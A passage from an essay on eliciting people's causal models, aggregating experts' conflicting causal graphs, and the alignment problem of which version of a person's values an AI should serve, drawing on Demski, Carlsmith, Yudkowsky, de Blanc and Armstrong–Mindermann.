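The last step requires many numbers. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. If each cause can produce the effect independently of the others, five numbers are enough, because the effect is absent only when every cause that is present fails to produce it. Engineers call this a noisy-OR. The consultant had to say whether the causes worked independently or in combination, a question about mechanisms that she may never have considered.

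People can state a probability directly or reveal it by choosing between bets. Suppose the consultant is equally willing to bet on labor costs rising or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red. Her probability of labor costs rising is then 0.3, assuming she only wants to win the bet. Structured protocols add safeguards. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts review the evidence, give a plausible range for a quantity and then narrow it. A facilitator fits a distribution to their answers and shows them what it implies, so that they can revise it.

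Researchers usually judge such probabilities by their calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. American weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are well calibrated, but most people do badly when they have to state ranges. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and 43% of the right answers fell outside them.

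An SCM of an overconfident person's beliefs should be overconfident too, so good calibration is not the aim. But the ranges a person gives also depend on how the question is asked. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people are less overconfident when they give a lower and an upper limit separately than when they give a single range. If the same person gives a narrow range when asked one way and a wide one when asked the other, the modeler can't use calibration to decide which range is the person's belief.

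### How often people agree on a graph

Zečević and colleagues, who hypothesize that people's causal beliefs form an SCM, surveyed 22 people and asked them about the arrows directly instead of interviewing them. The survey used four everyday examples with two, three, three and four variables. For each pair of variables, participants said whether one affected the other and in which direction. If a variable had several causes, they also said which mattered more.

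People's answers formed only a few clusters, although they varied more as the number of variables grew. Zečević and colleagues take the clusters as support for their hypothesis and suggest that the variation came from harder questions and fatigue. Some of the variation arises simply because more variables make more pairs to judge. If people give the usual answer for each pair 90% of the time, independently, 90% of them will draw the usual graph for two variables (one pair), 73% for three (three pairs) and 53% for four (six pairs). The clusters show that people share knowledge, for instance that it is colder higher up, but they don't show that people store it as an SCM.

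Some of the disagreement was about the meaning of words. One example involved treatment, recovery and a patient's "pre-condition". Some participants apparently took a higher value of "pre-condition" to mean a longer history of illness, and others took it to mean better health, so they drew arrows with opposite signs even though they agreed about the medicine. One person drew a loop, probably because treatment speeds recovery and recovery reduces the need for treatment. Another seems to have considered only variables that were next to each other on the page.

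Nobody drew an arrow from pre-condition to treatment. The example comes from a study of kidney stones, in which that arrow changes the conclusion:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% recovered | 87% recovered |
| Large stones | 73% | 69% |
| All patients | 78% | 83% |

Open surgery did better for both sizes of stone but worse overall, because surgeons used it more often for large stones. In a model without the arrow, the bottom row would be taken as the effect of treatment, and the wrong procedure would look better. Zečević and colleagues conclude that people don't expect the connection, but most people presumably know that doctors look at a patient before choosing a treatment. The participants may have thought of treatment as a way to bring about recovery, not as something with its own causes.

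Coders who read the same text also disagree about its graph. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Peter Andre and colleagues, who asked people to explain in full sentences why inflation had risen. Two assistants turned the replies into causal graphs. If one assistant drew a particular link, there was a 77% chance that the other did too. They drew identical graphs for 51% of the replies, but the chance of an identical graph fell to 21% when one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect. Indirect effects are most of what distinguishes a causal graph from a list of causes. Ambuehl and colleagues leave open whether better language software would help, or whether many replies don't correspond to a single graph.

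### Stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from choices

Halpern and Piermont's method infers a person's model from choices, so it doesn't rely on words or drawings, but it needs an impractical number of choices. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a more modest approach from 2025 by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen. In it, the person controls one variable and cares about one outcome, like an employee who controls only effort and cares only about pay. The employee's choices can reveal the shortest causal routes from effort to pay, and which variables the employee thinks affect both effort and something else. They can't reveal whether the employee believes effort improves colleagues' moods if those moods have no effect on pay. The method also assumes the employee fits the model to the data without mistakes.

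Ambuehl and Huang (2025) compared people's stated beliefs with their choices. Participants spent 100 rounds with a system of three yes-or-no variables. They then stated the probability of each variable under every intervention, and also drew a graph. The stated probabilities predicted their choices well, but the graphs predicted neither the choices nor the probabilities.

One reason may be that a drawing cannot show doubt about the graph itself. Suppose A and B each occur half the time, and each occurs in 80% of the cases where the other does. Someone who is 60% sure that A causes B and 40% sure that B causes A should say that producing A makes B 68% likely (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and that producing B makes A 62% likely. A single arrow would give 80% for one and 50% for the other. Ambuehl and Huang therefore tested whether each person's list fitted any mixture of graphs. A person who says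 80% in both directions would fail this test, because both arrows would have to be certain at once. People's lists were about three times closer to the best mixture than random answers would be, though much of the variation remained unexplained.

These results favor lists, but lists can be long. With 23 variables, as in the airline map, asking how each variable responds when somebody sets another to either of two values takes 1,012 questions. The people in the experiment had also just learned a small artificial system, so it is harder to know whether a list would predict what people do about inflation or their health. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites a study on climate change in which the causes people named predicted the policies they preferred. That is encouraging, although people may also name causes that justify a policy they already like.

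### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

Having a language model ask a thousand questions costs less than having a researcher ask them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had a language model interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then used the transcripts to simulate each participant. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

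Comparing the simulations with people's own consistency is a sensible way to validate them, since a stand-in shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers better than that person does. But the survey covered attitudes and behavior, and two people can give the same answers for different causal reasons. Stand-ins may also reason too well. OpenAI's o3 made no Markov violations in Dettki's tests, so it would be a poor substitute for students who make them regularly. A stricter validation would compare the simulation's list of intervention effects with the person's list, and then with what the person does.

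### Whether asking creates the model

The student who added an arrow from mileage to performance probably already believed in that link, because most people who shop for used cars do. The consultant, however, had talked about the decision for two hours without mentioning her new links, and may have worked them out in response to the questionnaire. Ambuehl and colleagues warn that asking about every possible relation can point people to causal paths they would otherwise have ignored.

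This makes accuracy a doubtful measure of success. In a 2025 study that Ambuehl and colleagues review, lists matched how a physical system worked more closely than drawings did, perhaps because people filling in a list have to consider every connection. That is an advantage for anyone who wants good predictions about the system, but the list may have changed what the person believed beforehand, which is a problem if those earlier beliefs are what a researcher wants to know. A list might even predict choices because people act on the beliefs they formed while filling it in. Researchers could check this by comparing the choices of people who made a list with those of people who didn't.

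Elicitation seems most like reading off a model when investigators record which causes people mention and whether each one helps or harms. It does more to create the model when investigators fill in missing arrows, indirect effects and exact probabilities. On these details, coders disagree and the form of the question matters. Investigators can track the difference by marking each arrow as volunteered, accepted when asked, or added by the investigator, and each missing arrow as denied or never discussed. This makes the model harder to use, because a missing arrow that nobody discussed no longer justifies an independence assumption. Ten such gaps leave at least 1,024 possible graphs to compare, even if the direction of every possible arrow is known.

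## Experts whose causal models disagree

Interviews with several people about the same subject usually produce several causal graphs, which have to be combined to get a single model. Suppose an aid agency asks two experts what leads to famine in a region. Both say that low rainfall reduces crop yields and that poor yields lead to famine. The first expert thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields. The second thinks conflict doesn't affect yields but causes famine directly, for instance by disrupting food distribution. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) introduced this kind of example, and *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) uses it to illustrate a method for choosing an intervention when experts disagree.

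### Why voting and averaging fail

The agency could let the experts vote on each arrow. Let A be poor crop yields, B famine and C political conflict, and suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Graph | A → B? | B → C? | C → A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B → C | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | B → C → A | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | C → A → B | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | a loop | yes | yes | yes |

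The majority's arrows form a loop, although no expert drew one. It appears only because the vote combines parts of stories that contradict each other. Such a loop might exist, though none of the experts said so, if a bad harvest in one year leads to fighting that ruins the next harvest. Separate variables for each year could represent that, as with the dominoes.

Averaging probabilities can also make two events dependent when everyone agrees they are independent. Suppose two people agree that drought and political instability are independent, but one gives each a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. Each event has an average probability of 0.5, so if they were independent in the averaged model, the probability of both would be 0.25. But the first person gives both happening a probability of 0.81 and the second gives it 0.01, which average 0.41. In the averaged model, learning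 that there is a drought therefore raises the probability of instability from 0.5 to 0.82.

This increase makes some sense for an outsider who doesn't know whom to believe, because a drought is evidence that the first person is right. But both people deny any connection between drought and instability, so the increase is unjustified as a claim about the region. With equal weights, the error is a quarter of the product of the two disagreements, which here is 0.8 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.16. It is zero only if the two people agree about at least one of the probabilities.

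Other ways of combining probabilities don't easily avoid this problem. Bradley and colleagues point out that weighted averaging is the only method that meets two modest conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event, and must be zero if all of theirs are zero. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner showed in 1984 that many methods that break the first condition, including geometric averaging, also fail to preserve independence.

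### An impossibility theorem

Bradley and colleagues prove that the trouble with voting is also general. If there are at least three variables, no rule for combining causal graphs can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of loop-free graphs.
- Its result never contains a loop.
- It is unbiased, meaning that it decides whether to include an arrow only from people's opinions about that arrow, and treats "yes" and "no" alike.
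- It doesn't always adopt the graph of one particular person.

The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together, because a rule that considers each arrow separately can't reject the last arrow of a loop on the grounds that it has already accepted the others. The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Avoiding its conclusion requires giving up one of the conditions.

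| Way out | Condition given up | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Combine graphs only if everyone agrees on the order of events in time | Works for every combination | The three famine experts don't agree on an order |
| Allow loops | No loops | Most methods for SCMs no longer apply |
| Require a large majority for each arrow | Unbiased | Few arrows may survive |
| Vote on arrows in turn and leave out any that would complete a loop | Unbiased | The result depends on the order of the votes |
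| Choose the loop-free graph that differs least from people's graphs in total | Unbiased | There may be ties |
| Let one trusted expert draw the graph | No single person decides | The others' causal opinions don't count |

With m variables, a majority rule is guaranteed to prevent loops only if the share of experts who must accept each arrow is higher than (m − 1)/m. For four variables, that is more than three quarters of the experts, and for the 23 concepts in the airline consultant's map, it is about 96%. Choosing the closest graph doesn't resolve the three famine experts' disagreement either, because their own three graphs tie.

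Voting on arrows can also hide an agreement. Suppose three experts agree that conflict leads to famine, but one says it does so by reducing yields, another by blocking roads and the third by closing markets. None of these arrows gets a majority, so in the group's graph conflict has no effect on famine. Bradley and colleagues mention this kind of case but don't propose a solution.

The recommended method is to settle the graph first and then average the experts' probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agreed graph has no arrow between drought and instability, so the average is 0.5 for each, and multiplying them gives the correct joint probability of 0.25. The agency can also give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict.

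But an expert who rejects the group's graph may not know how to answer the questions about probabilities. Suppose the group's graph has an arrow from poor harvests to conflict, while one expert believes that conflict causes poor harvests. She thinks conflict has a 20% chance, and that the chance of a poor harvest is 90% with conflict and 15% without it. Observing a poor harvest would raise her probability of conflict to 60%. If somebody ruined the harvest on purpose, her probability of conflict would stay at 20%. The agency could use either number. It could also ask her to assume the group's graph is right, but Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear how her answer would follow from her own beliefs.

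### Merging only what fits together

Alrajeh and colleagues don't try to merge models that contradict each other. In their method, two models are compatible if, for every variable that both contain, one of the models is at least as detailed about its causes and otherwise agrees with the other. Take famine as the shared variable. The more detailed model must meet three requirements:

1. Of the variables that the simpler model also contains, the nearest causes of famine in the detailed model are exactly the direct causes in the simpler one. The detailed model may add steps in between, such as blocked roads between conflict and famine.
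2. Outside factors affect famine only through those causes. A looser version allows other outside factors if they stay at default values.
3. If somebody sets all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, both give the same result for famine.

The merged model takes the equation for each variable from whichever model is more detailed about it. Whatever an expert's model implies about its own variables remains true in the merged model, at least while outside factors that the expert left out keep their default values. The merged model can also be used to answer questions that neither expert could, such as what would happen if someone changed both a variable known only to the first expert and one known only to the second.

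The two famine experts' models fail this test. If we hold yields fixed and increase conflict, the second expert expects more famine and the first doesn't. A third expert agrees with the second but adds that government corruption causes conflict. If their equations match, the second and third models are compatible, and merging them gives the third.

The agency then assigns a weight to each compatible combination of experts. Suppose its confidence in the three experts is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. For each combination, it multiplies the probability that those experts are right by the probability that the rest are wrong, then scales the results to add up to 1.

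| Who is right | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only expert 3 | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The first expert's model therefore remains a separate possibility. The agency evaluates an intervention by adding up the weights of the models in which the intervention works. Suppose rainfall is normal and conflict is causing a famine. Protecting farms from the fighting would end the famine only if the first expert is right, which has a probability of 0.14. Removing corrupt officials would work only in the third expert's model, which is also the merged one, so its probability of success is 0.30/0.56, or 0.54. A ceasefire would work in all the models, so its probability of success is 1.

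That certainty is misleading, because the method assumes that at least one expert is right. The agency's own numbers gave a 12% chance that all three are wrong. If the agency kept that possibility and assumed that a ceasefire would fail in that case, the probability of success would be 0.56/0.68, or 0.82.

The calculation also assumes that each expert is right or wrong independently of the others, except that experts with incompatible models can't all be right. Adding the third expert lowers the first expert's weight from 0.31 to 0.14. This drop is reasonable if the third expert studied the region separately, but not if she learned her view from the second.

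Alrajeh and colleagues say that their merging method meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except equal treatment of "yes" and "no". But it merges only compatible models, so it also fails the condition that a method must work for every combination of models. When the experts' models are incompatible, it returns several weighted models instead of one.

### Models that fit in part

Sometimes two models conflict in only one part. Alrajeh and colleagues built two models from a study of how prisoners become radicalized, one for a prison in Pennsylvania and one for the Texas system. In both, radicalization depends on order in the prison, the boundary between prisoners and radical communities outside, and the prison's leadership. But in the Pennsylvania model, order depends on corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around, while in the Texas model it depends on rapid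 growth in prisoner numbers, the use of prisoners to help keep order, and deprivation.

The responsible agency could split both models into parts and merge only the compatible ones. The parts about the boundary are compatible. In both prisons, changing the rules on street clothes or religious services could change the boundary. The agency could also keep all six causes of order and leave the equation undefined where neither model gives an answer. The merged model then can't predict what would happen in a prison with both lax management and rapid growth.

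The two prison models may not disagree, since each could omit causes that the other includes. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) deals with this by recording which possible causes each expert considered for each variable. In one example, two experts model a chemical reaction between A and B. The first knows that the reaction needs a total of at least 9 units when it is freezing, 5 when it is cool and 4 when it is hot. The second never considered the effect of temperature on the reaction and thinks it always needs 5. However, the second knows that freezing temperatures add 2 units to the production of B, which the first overlooked.

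For each variable, Friedenberg and Halpern prefer the expert who considered everything the other did and whose equation gives the other's results under some conditions. The first expert's equation for the reaction matches the second's when it is cool, and the second's equation for B matches the first's whenever it isn't freezing. The combined model therefore uses the first expert's equation for the reaction and the second's for B. With 5 units of A and a normal supply of 2 units of B, the first expert would predict no reaction in freezing weather, because the total of 7 is below the required 9. The combined model predicts a reaction, because the second expert's equation gives 4 units of B in freezing weather, which brings the total to 9.

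The same approach could reconcile the two famine experts if the first never thought about direct effects of conflict and the second never thought about its effect on yields. With suitable equations, conflict would then cause famine by both routes. If each expert had considered the other's arrow and rejected it, they would still disagree. A modeler can therefore use this method only if the interviews distinguished arrows that people denied from arrows that nobody discussed.

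### Shared words and disputed facts

All these methods assume that experts mean the same thing by the same variable, as Alrajeh and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose one expert calls it a famine when food prices double and another only when people starve. They may draw different arrows from conflict to "famine" even though they expect the same events. They may also draw the same arrow while talking about different things, and the test for compatibility wouldn't detect the difference in meaning.

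Differences in level of detail are easier to handle. If one expert counts deaths in each district and the other counts only the total, Beckers and Halpern's conditions for a sound summary can show whether the second model is a coarser version of the first. But those conditions don't determine which of two meanings of "famine" to use. The choice matters more for words like "health". A patient may mean being able to live independently, while a doctor means good test results. If a merged model has one variable for both, an AI that looks for a match to that variable will find at most one of the two things they care about.

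The weights represent the probability that each expert is right, so they also assume that experts disagree about facts. One expert may say that drought caused the famine, and another that the government caused it, because it should have stored grain. As with the missing pens, the two may agree about what would have happened under every intervention. Giving one of them a weight of 0.6 would then be a judgment about what governments ought to do.

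### Agreement as evidence of truth

Zečević and colleagues suggest that if we collect many people's causal models, the parts the models share will be true in most practical cases. They add that this is not guaranteed, because everyone could be wrong.

Taking a majority vote on each arrow works well if people make independent mistakes. If each of 21 people has a 70% chance of being right about an arrow, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that everyone has learned the same mistake from the same source, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people we ask.

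All 22 participants in Zečević and colleagues' own survey mistakenly left out the arrow from a patient's condition to the choice of kidney stone treatment. People may be especially likely to share omissions like this, because a cause that one person doesn't think of may not occur to others either.

Research on fisheries suggests that the mix of people matters more than their number. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and Jetter found that averaging the mental models of diverse resource users gave better results than averaging those of more similar users. A larger sample could do worse than a smaller one, but larger samples did better when they averaged within each type of user first and then across types.

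Errors shared within each group would explain this pattern. Suppose the true strength of an effect is 0.5, anglers put it at 0.9, and commercial fishers and managers both put it at 0.3. With ten people from each group, the average estimate is 0.5. Adding 70 more anglers raises it to 0.78, but averaging the three groups' averages still gives 0.5.

*The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021) found a similar advantage for diverse groups in the Massachusetts striped bass fishery. Scientists who didn't know which groups had produced the models ranked the diverse groups' models higher. This is good evidence that diversity removes errors that scientists can recognize, but the ranking can't reveal errors that the scientists share.

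### A model that nobody holds

An aid agency that wants to know what causes famine doesn't need anybody to believe the combined model, but belief matters when the aim is to represent what people think. Suppose one parent thinks strict rules raise a child's happiness by 4 points, and the other thinks they lower it by 4. The average effect is zero. An AI that used this average as "the human world model" would conclude that people consider strictness irrelevant to happiness, although both parents think it matters a great deal. It would also predict both parents' behavior badly, and neither parent could say whether the AI had matched the variable correctly.

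Combining people's causal graphs one pair of variables at a time can produce a graph that nobody drew. Zečević and colleagues combined their participants' answers this way, taking the most popular answer for each pair, and also by taking the complete graph that most people drew. In the kidney stone example, the pairwise method chose the wrong kind of arrow between the patient's condition and recovery, while the complete graph led to the correct explanation.

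Majority voting sometimes produces a graph that one of the experts holds. Bradley and colleagues show that this happens if the number of experts is odd and we can line them up so that, for every arrow, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The majority's graph is then the middle expert's, though it still leaves out what the others believe.

A combined model can be a good representation even if nobody holds it. The death of Peter Connelly, an abused child known as Baby P, led to inquiries into the police, doctors, social services and courts. Alrajeh and colleagues note that no expert in the case covered more than one of these areas. A merged model would be larger than anything one expert believed, but each expert could check their own part of it. In contrast, neither parent would accept any part of the average of their beliefs.

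When people's models contradict each other, a modeler can keep them separate, or use a credal set if they disagree only about probabilities. *Developing shared qualitative models for complex systems*, which describes a procedure for building a model with a team, recommends identifying both similarities and differences between people's models, partly because unnoticed differences can lead to disputes and failed plans. Keeping every model is impractical for large groups. If 22 people's models were all compatible, Alrajeh and colleagues' method would have to weigh more than four million combinations. A modeler could instead group people with similar models and look in the AI's model for a separate match for each group. The AI could then check whether an action looks good to both the strict parent and the lenient one, but somebody would still have to decide what the AI should do when the answers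 differ.

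## The believer in ghosts and the choice between actual and corrected beliefs

Even an AI that serves only one person may have to choose between conflicting models, because people change their minds. Wentworth asked what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy when ghosts don't exist. Abram Demski, in a follow-up also titled *The Pointers Problem*, points out that this case isn't hard as it stands, because nobody needs to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. Demski therefore makes the case harder in two steps.

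In the first step, the ghosts are important to a person we can call Ines. Like nearly everyone she knows, she tries to keep the ghosts of her ancestors happy, and she mentions them when she explains why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then she learns that ghosts don't exist. This would still be manageable if her beliefs and values already determined how she would respond, because an AI could work that out. In the second step, Ines would no longer know what is right. Someone might be able to predict her reaction, but she wouldn't trust that reaction and would want to think carefully first.

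Demski describes three possible reactions, which suggest different things about what Ines valued all along.

| Reaction | What she valued |
|---|---|
| She keeps her other values and stops explaining them by ghosts | Honesty and family for their own sake |
| She drops every value she explained by ghosts, and keeps pleasure, beauty and dancing | The ghosts' happiness, with honesty as a means to it |
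| She asks which values she would have come to hold anyway, and keeps those | Some things of each kind, and not having values that a false belief has warped |

Her earlier behavior may not show which of these is right. Suppose honesty is worth 10 to her, a for honesty itself and b for the happiness it gives the ghosts. As long as she believes that honesty always pleases them, her choices between lying and telling the truth depend only on the sum. Without the ghosts, only a remains, and it could be anything from 0 to 10. A chance to tell a lie that she thought the ghosts would approve of could separate a from b, but Ines may never have had one.

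### Four models of one believer

An SCM of Ines's beliefs could have variables for whether she lies and whether she burns incense, and a latent variable for the ghosts' happiness, which affects the harvest. Suppose she is 90% sure that the ghosts notice every lie, but only 30% sure that they would notice one told at a distant market. These credences contradict each other, because ghosts who notice every lie would notice that one too. A modeler could formalize at least four things:

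1. Her beliefs as they are, including the contradiction.
2. The nearest coherent version. The smallest change sets both credences to 60%, as in the repair of the answers about Linda.
3. The beliefs she would reach with more information and reflection.
4. A better model of the world, such as the AI's, with her concerns carried over.

| Model | A lie at the market | Incense | What the modeler has to choose |
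|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | The ghosts notice with probability 30%, or at least 90% | Worth burning | Which answer to use |
| Nearest coherent version | The ghosts notice with probability 60% | Worth burning | How to measure the size of a change |
| After reflection | Depends on which of the three reactions she has | Pointless, unless she likes it for other reasons | How the reflection proceeds |
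| Better model | Depends on what replaces the ghosts | Depends on what replaces the ghosts | What, if anything, corresponds to a happy ghost |

No probability distribution fits both of Ines's credences, so the first option is not an SCM, and the modeler would have to keep a list of her answers. The second is an SCM, but it still contains ghosts, because false beliefs can be coherent. Only the last two options take account of what she has learned.

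### Advice from a better-informed self

The third option resembles a family of philosophical theories. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of that person would want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states the view as follows: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed self therefore advises the actual person, who need not copy it. A fully informed Ines has no use for a book about why people believe in ghosts, but may want the actual Ines to read one. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and expected all fully rational people to agree eventually. If he is right, reflection would leave only one of the three reactions.

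Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives examples that make such theories attractive. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a robot without feelings, and Alfred would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew this. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer, but wishes she didn't. Carlsmith argues that Alfred is simply mistaken about how to get what he wants, whereas correcting Harriet requires favoring one of her desires over another. Burning incense for ghosts is like taking Doggo to the park, because the reason for doing it disappears once the facts are known. Honesty is more like Harriet's case, because learning that no ghost is watching doesn't settle whether Ines should still mind lying.

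Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that a single advisor would have to know what many different lives feel like from the inside, and some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them doesn't know about the alternatives. An advisor who knows that there are no ghosts, for example, can't feel the comfort that Ines gets from talking to her dead grandmother.

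Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's 1995 review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. She also thinks that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, although people can have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count these ideals among the motivations. This helps with Ines only if she already has an ideal that isn't about ghosts, such as being honest when nobody is watching.

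Shemmer adds that an advisor can't reasonably want us to have a desire that would be irrational for us, so the advice has to depend on what the advisor could reliably convey. Until Ines has good reason to doubt that ghosts exist, giving up incense would seem to her like an insult to her family.

Carlsmith also doubts that a fully informed self would be recognizable. It might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It might recommend filling the world with tiny mirrors that compute something it can't explain to us, and warn that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. We couldn't tell whether it had discovered something precious or lost touch with everything we care about.

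### When the order of corrections matters

A person who eventually learns everything may end up with different values depending on what they learn first. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility, since people's values depend largely on whom they happen to meet and what they happen to read.

Suppose Ines gives up a value when she loses her last reason for it, and accepts new reasons only for values she still has. She is going to learn two facts: there are no ghosts, and people in a nearby town, who never believed in ghosts, are honest because they depend on each other's trust.

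- If she learns about the ghosts first, honesty loses its only support and she gives it up. When she hears about the town, she sees a chance to cheat trusting people.
- If she learns about the town first, honesty gains a second reason, and it survives when she learns about the ghosts.

Both versions of Ines know the same facts. Asking them which order was better may not help, because each is likely to approve of the order that produced her. As Carlsmith points out, someone could brainwash a person into valuing only paperclips and also into approving of the brainwashing. Asking the actual Ines how she wants to reflect avoids this problem, but she may have no opinion or several conflicting ones, and she could be wrong about which method would serve her best.

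The different orders may still lead to many of the same values. If Ines went on caring for her family under nearly all of them but stayed honest under only half, an AI could rely on the first value and treat the second as undecided.

### Extrapolating a person and translating a goal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied idealization to AI. It proposes that a powerful AI first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't really help him.

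In a similar example from Yudkowsky, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth, and so doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants. This matches Demski's first reaction, in which a person keeps the value after losing the false belief. But Yudkowsky assumes that Fred would react this way, while the open question for Ines is whether she would.

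Yudkowsky allows for such cases with three measures. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person now. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should not guess. It should also require stronger evidence to act on a wish than to avoid violating one. For example, people's distant future selves might be 80% likely to value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can understand. That could justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. An AI that is unsure about Ines could likewise preserve her family's shrine without building more.

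The outcome of the proposal still depends on the starting point. Yudkowsky accepts that different initial procedures may lead to different final ones, and that the programmers' choice could therefore have a large effect.

The fourth option is to carry the person's concerns over to a better model, which requires a translation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies an agent whose goal no longer makes sense in its new model of the world. For example, an agent's goal may be to maintain a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms.

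De Blanc's method finds a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U gives the utility of each old state, the utility of a new state s is the average of U over φ(s). A computer searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state, predicting the result of an action and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as using one model throughout. The two models should also predict similar observations.

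In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map found in ten searches matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and treats the new middle place as the old second or third place with about equal probability. An agent that wanted to stand at the right end should therefore still go there. If it had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give that place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

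De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. It also has a problem with ghosts. If every state of Ines's old model contains ghosts, φ has to assign them some level of happiness in every state of a world without ghosts. The best-fitting level is the one that predicts the right observations. Since Ines believes that happy ghosts bring good harvests, φ would tend to match good harvests with happy ghosts. An AI could then satisfy the translated goal with fertilizer, which might please Ines but isn't what she wanted for her grandmother.

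Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case an AI should recognize that instead of using the best one it can find. Depression is a milder case, because people talk about it as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI that modeled each problem separately might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't then try to convince people that depression has been cured, or fall back on people's cruder model.

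Demski suggests that the AI should use models that people themselves believe keep track of what they care about. For example, a patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can. This works because the patient still believes there is something to judge. Ines, however, would first have to decide what she now wants anyone to keep track of.

### Why behavior can't separate values from errors

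An AI can't avoid these choices by watching Ines closely to work out which of her beliefs are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behavior is a policy π, which specifies what they do in every situation. A planner and reward function fit that behavior if p(R) = π.

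They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data would not help. Here are five pairs that fit everything Ines does.

| Planner | What she values | How an AI would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Does what Ines does, whatever she values | Nothing | It has nothing to do |
| Always picks the best immediate action | Doing exactly what she does | Let her carry on |
| Always picks the worst immediate action | Not doing what she does | Stop her from doing it |
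| Plans fairly well, but believes in ghosts | Happy ghosts and a thriving family | Protect her family |
| Plans as the previous planner would with the opposite values | Miserable ghosts and a ruined family | Harm her family |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out any of these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Constructing any of the first three pairs from the policy takes only a little more code, so these are among the simplest possible. The last pair differs from the one before it only by two minus signs, so it is about as simple.

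They also argue, less formally, that the sensible fourth pair is more complex than the first three because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even in one person over time. They conclude that anyone who separates values from errors relies on "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people share many of them, which is why they often agree about each other's mistakes.

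The informal part is open to challenge, because the shortest program for Ines's behavior might calculate what someone with her values and beliefs would do. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the first three. Simplicity helps physicists in the same way, since a short law with some starting conditions takes less space than a list of every observation. But this challenge doesn't rule out the pair with the minus signs.

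Another reply is that values and planning are not separate parts of a person. On this view, a steady tendency to seek out ice cream is a way of valuing it, so nobody could hate ice cream and seek it out through perfectly bad planning. This rules out the reversed pair, but only by assuming this account of valuing. It also makes it harder to call Ines's incense a mistake.

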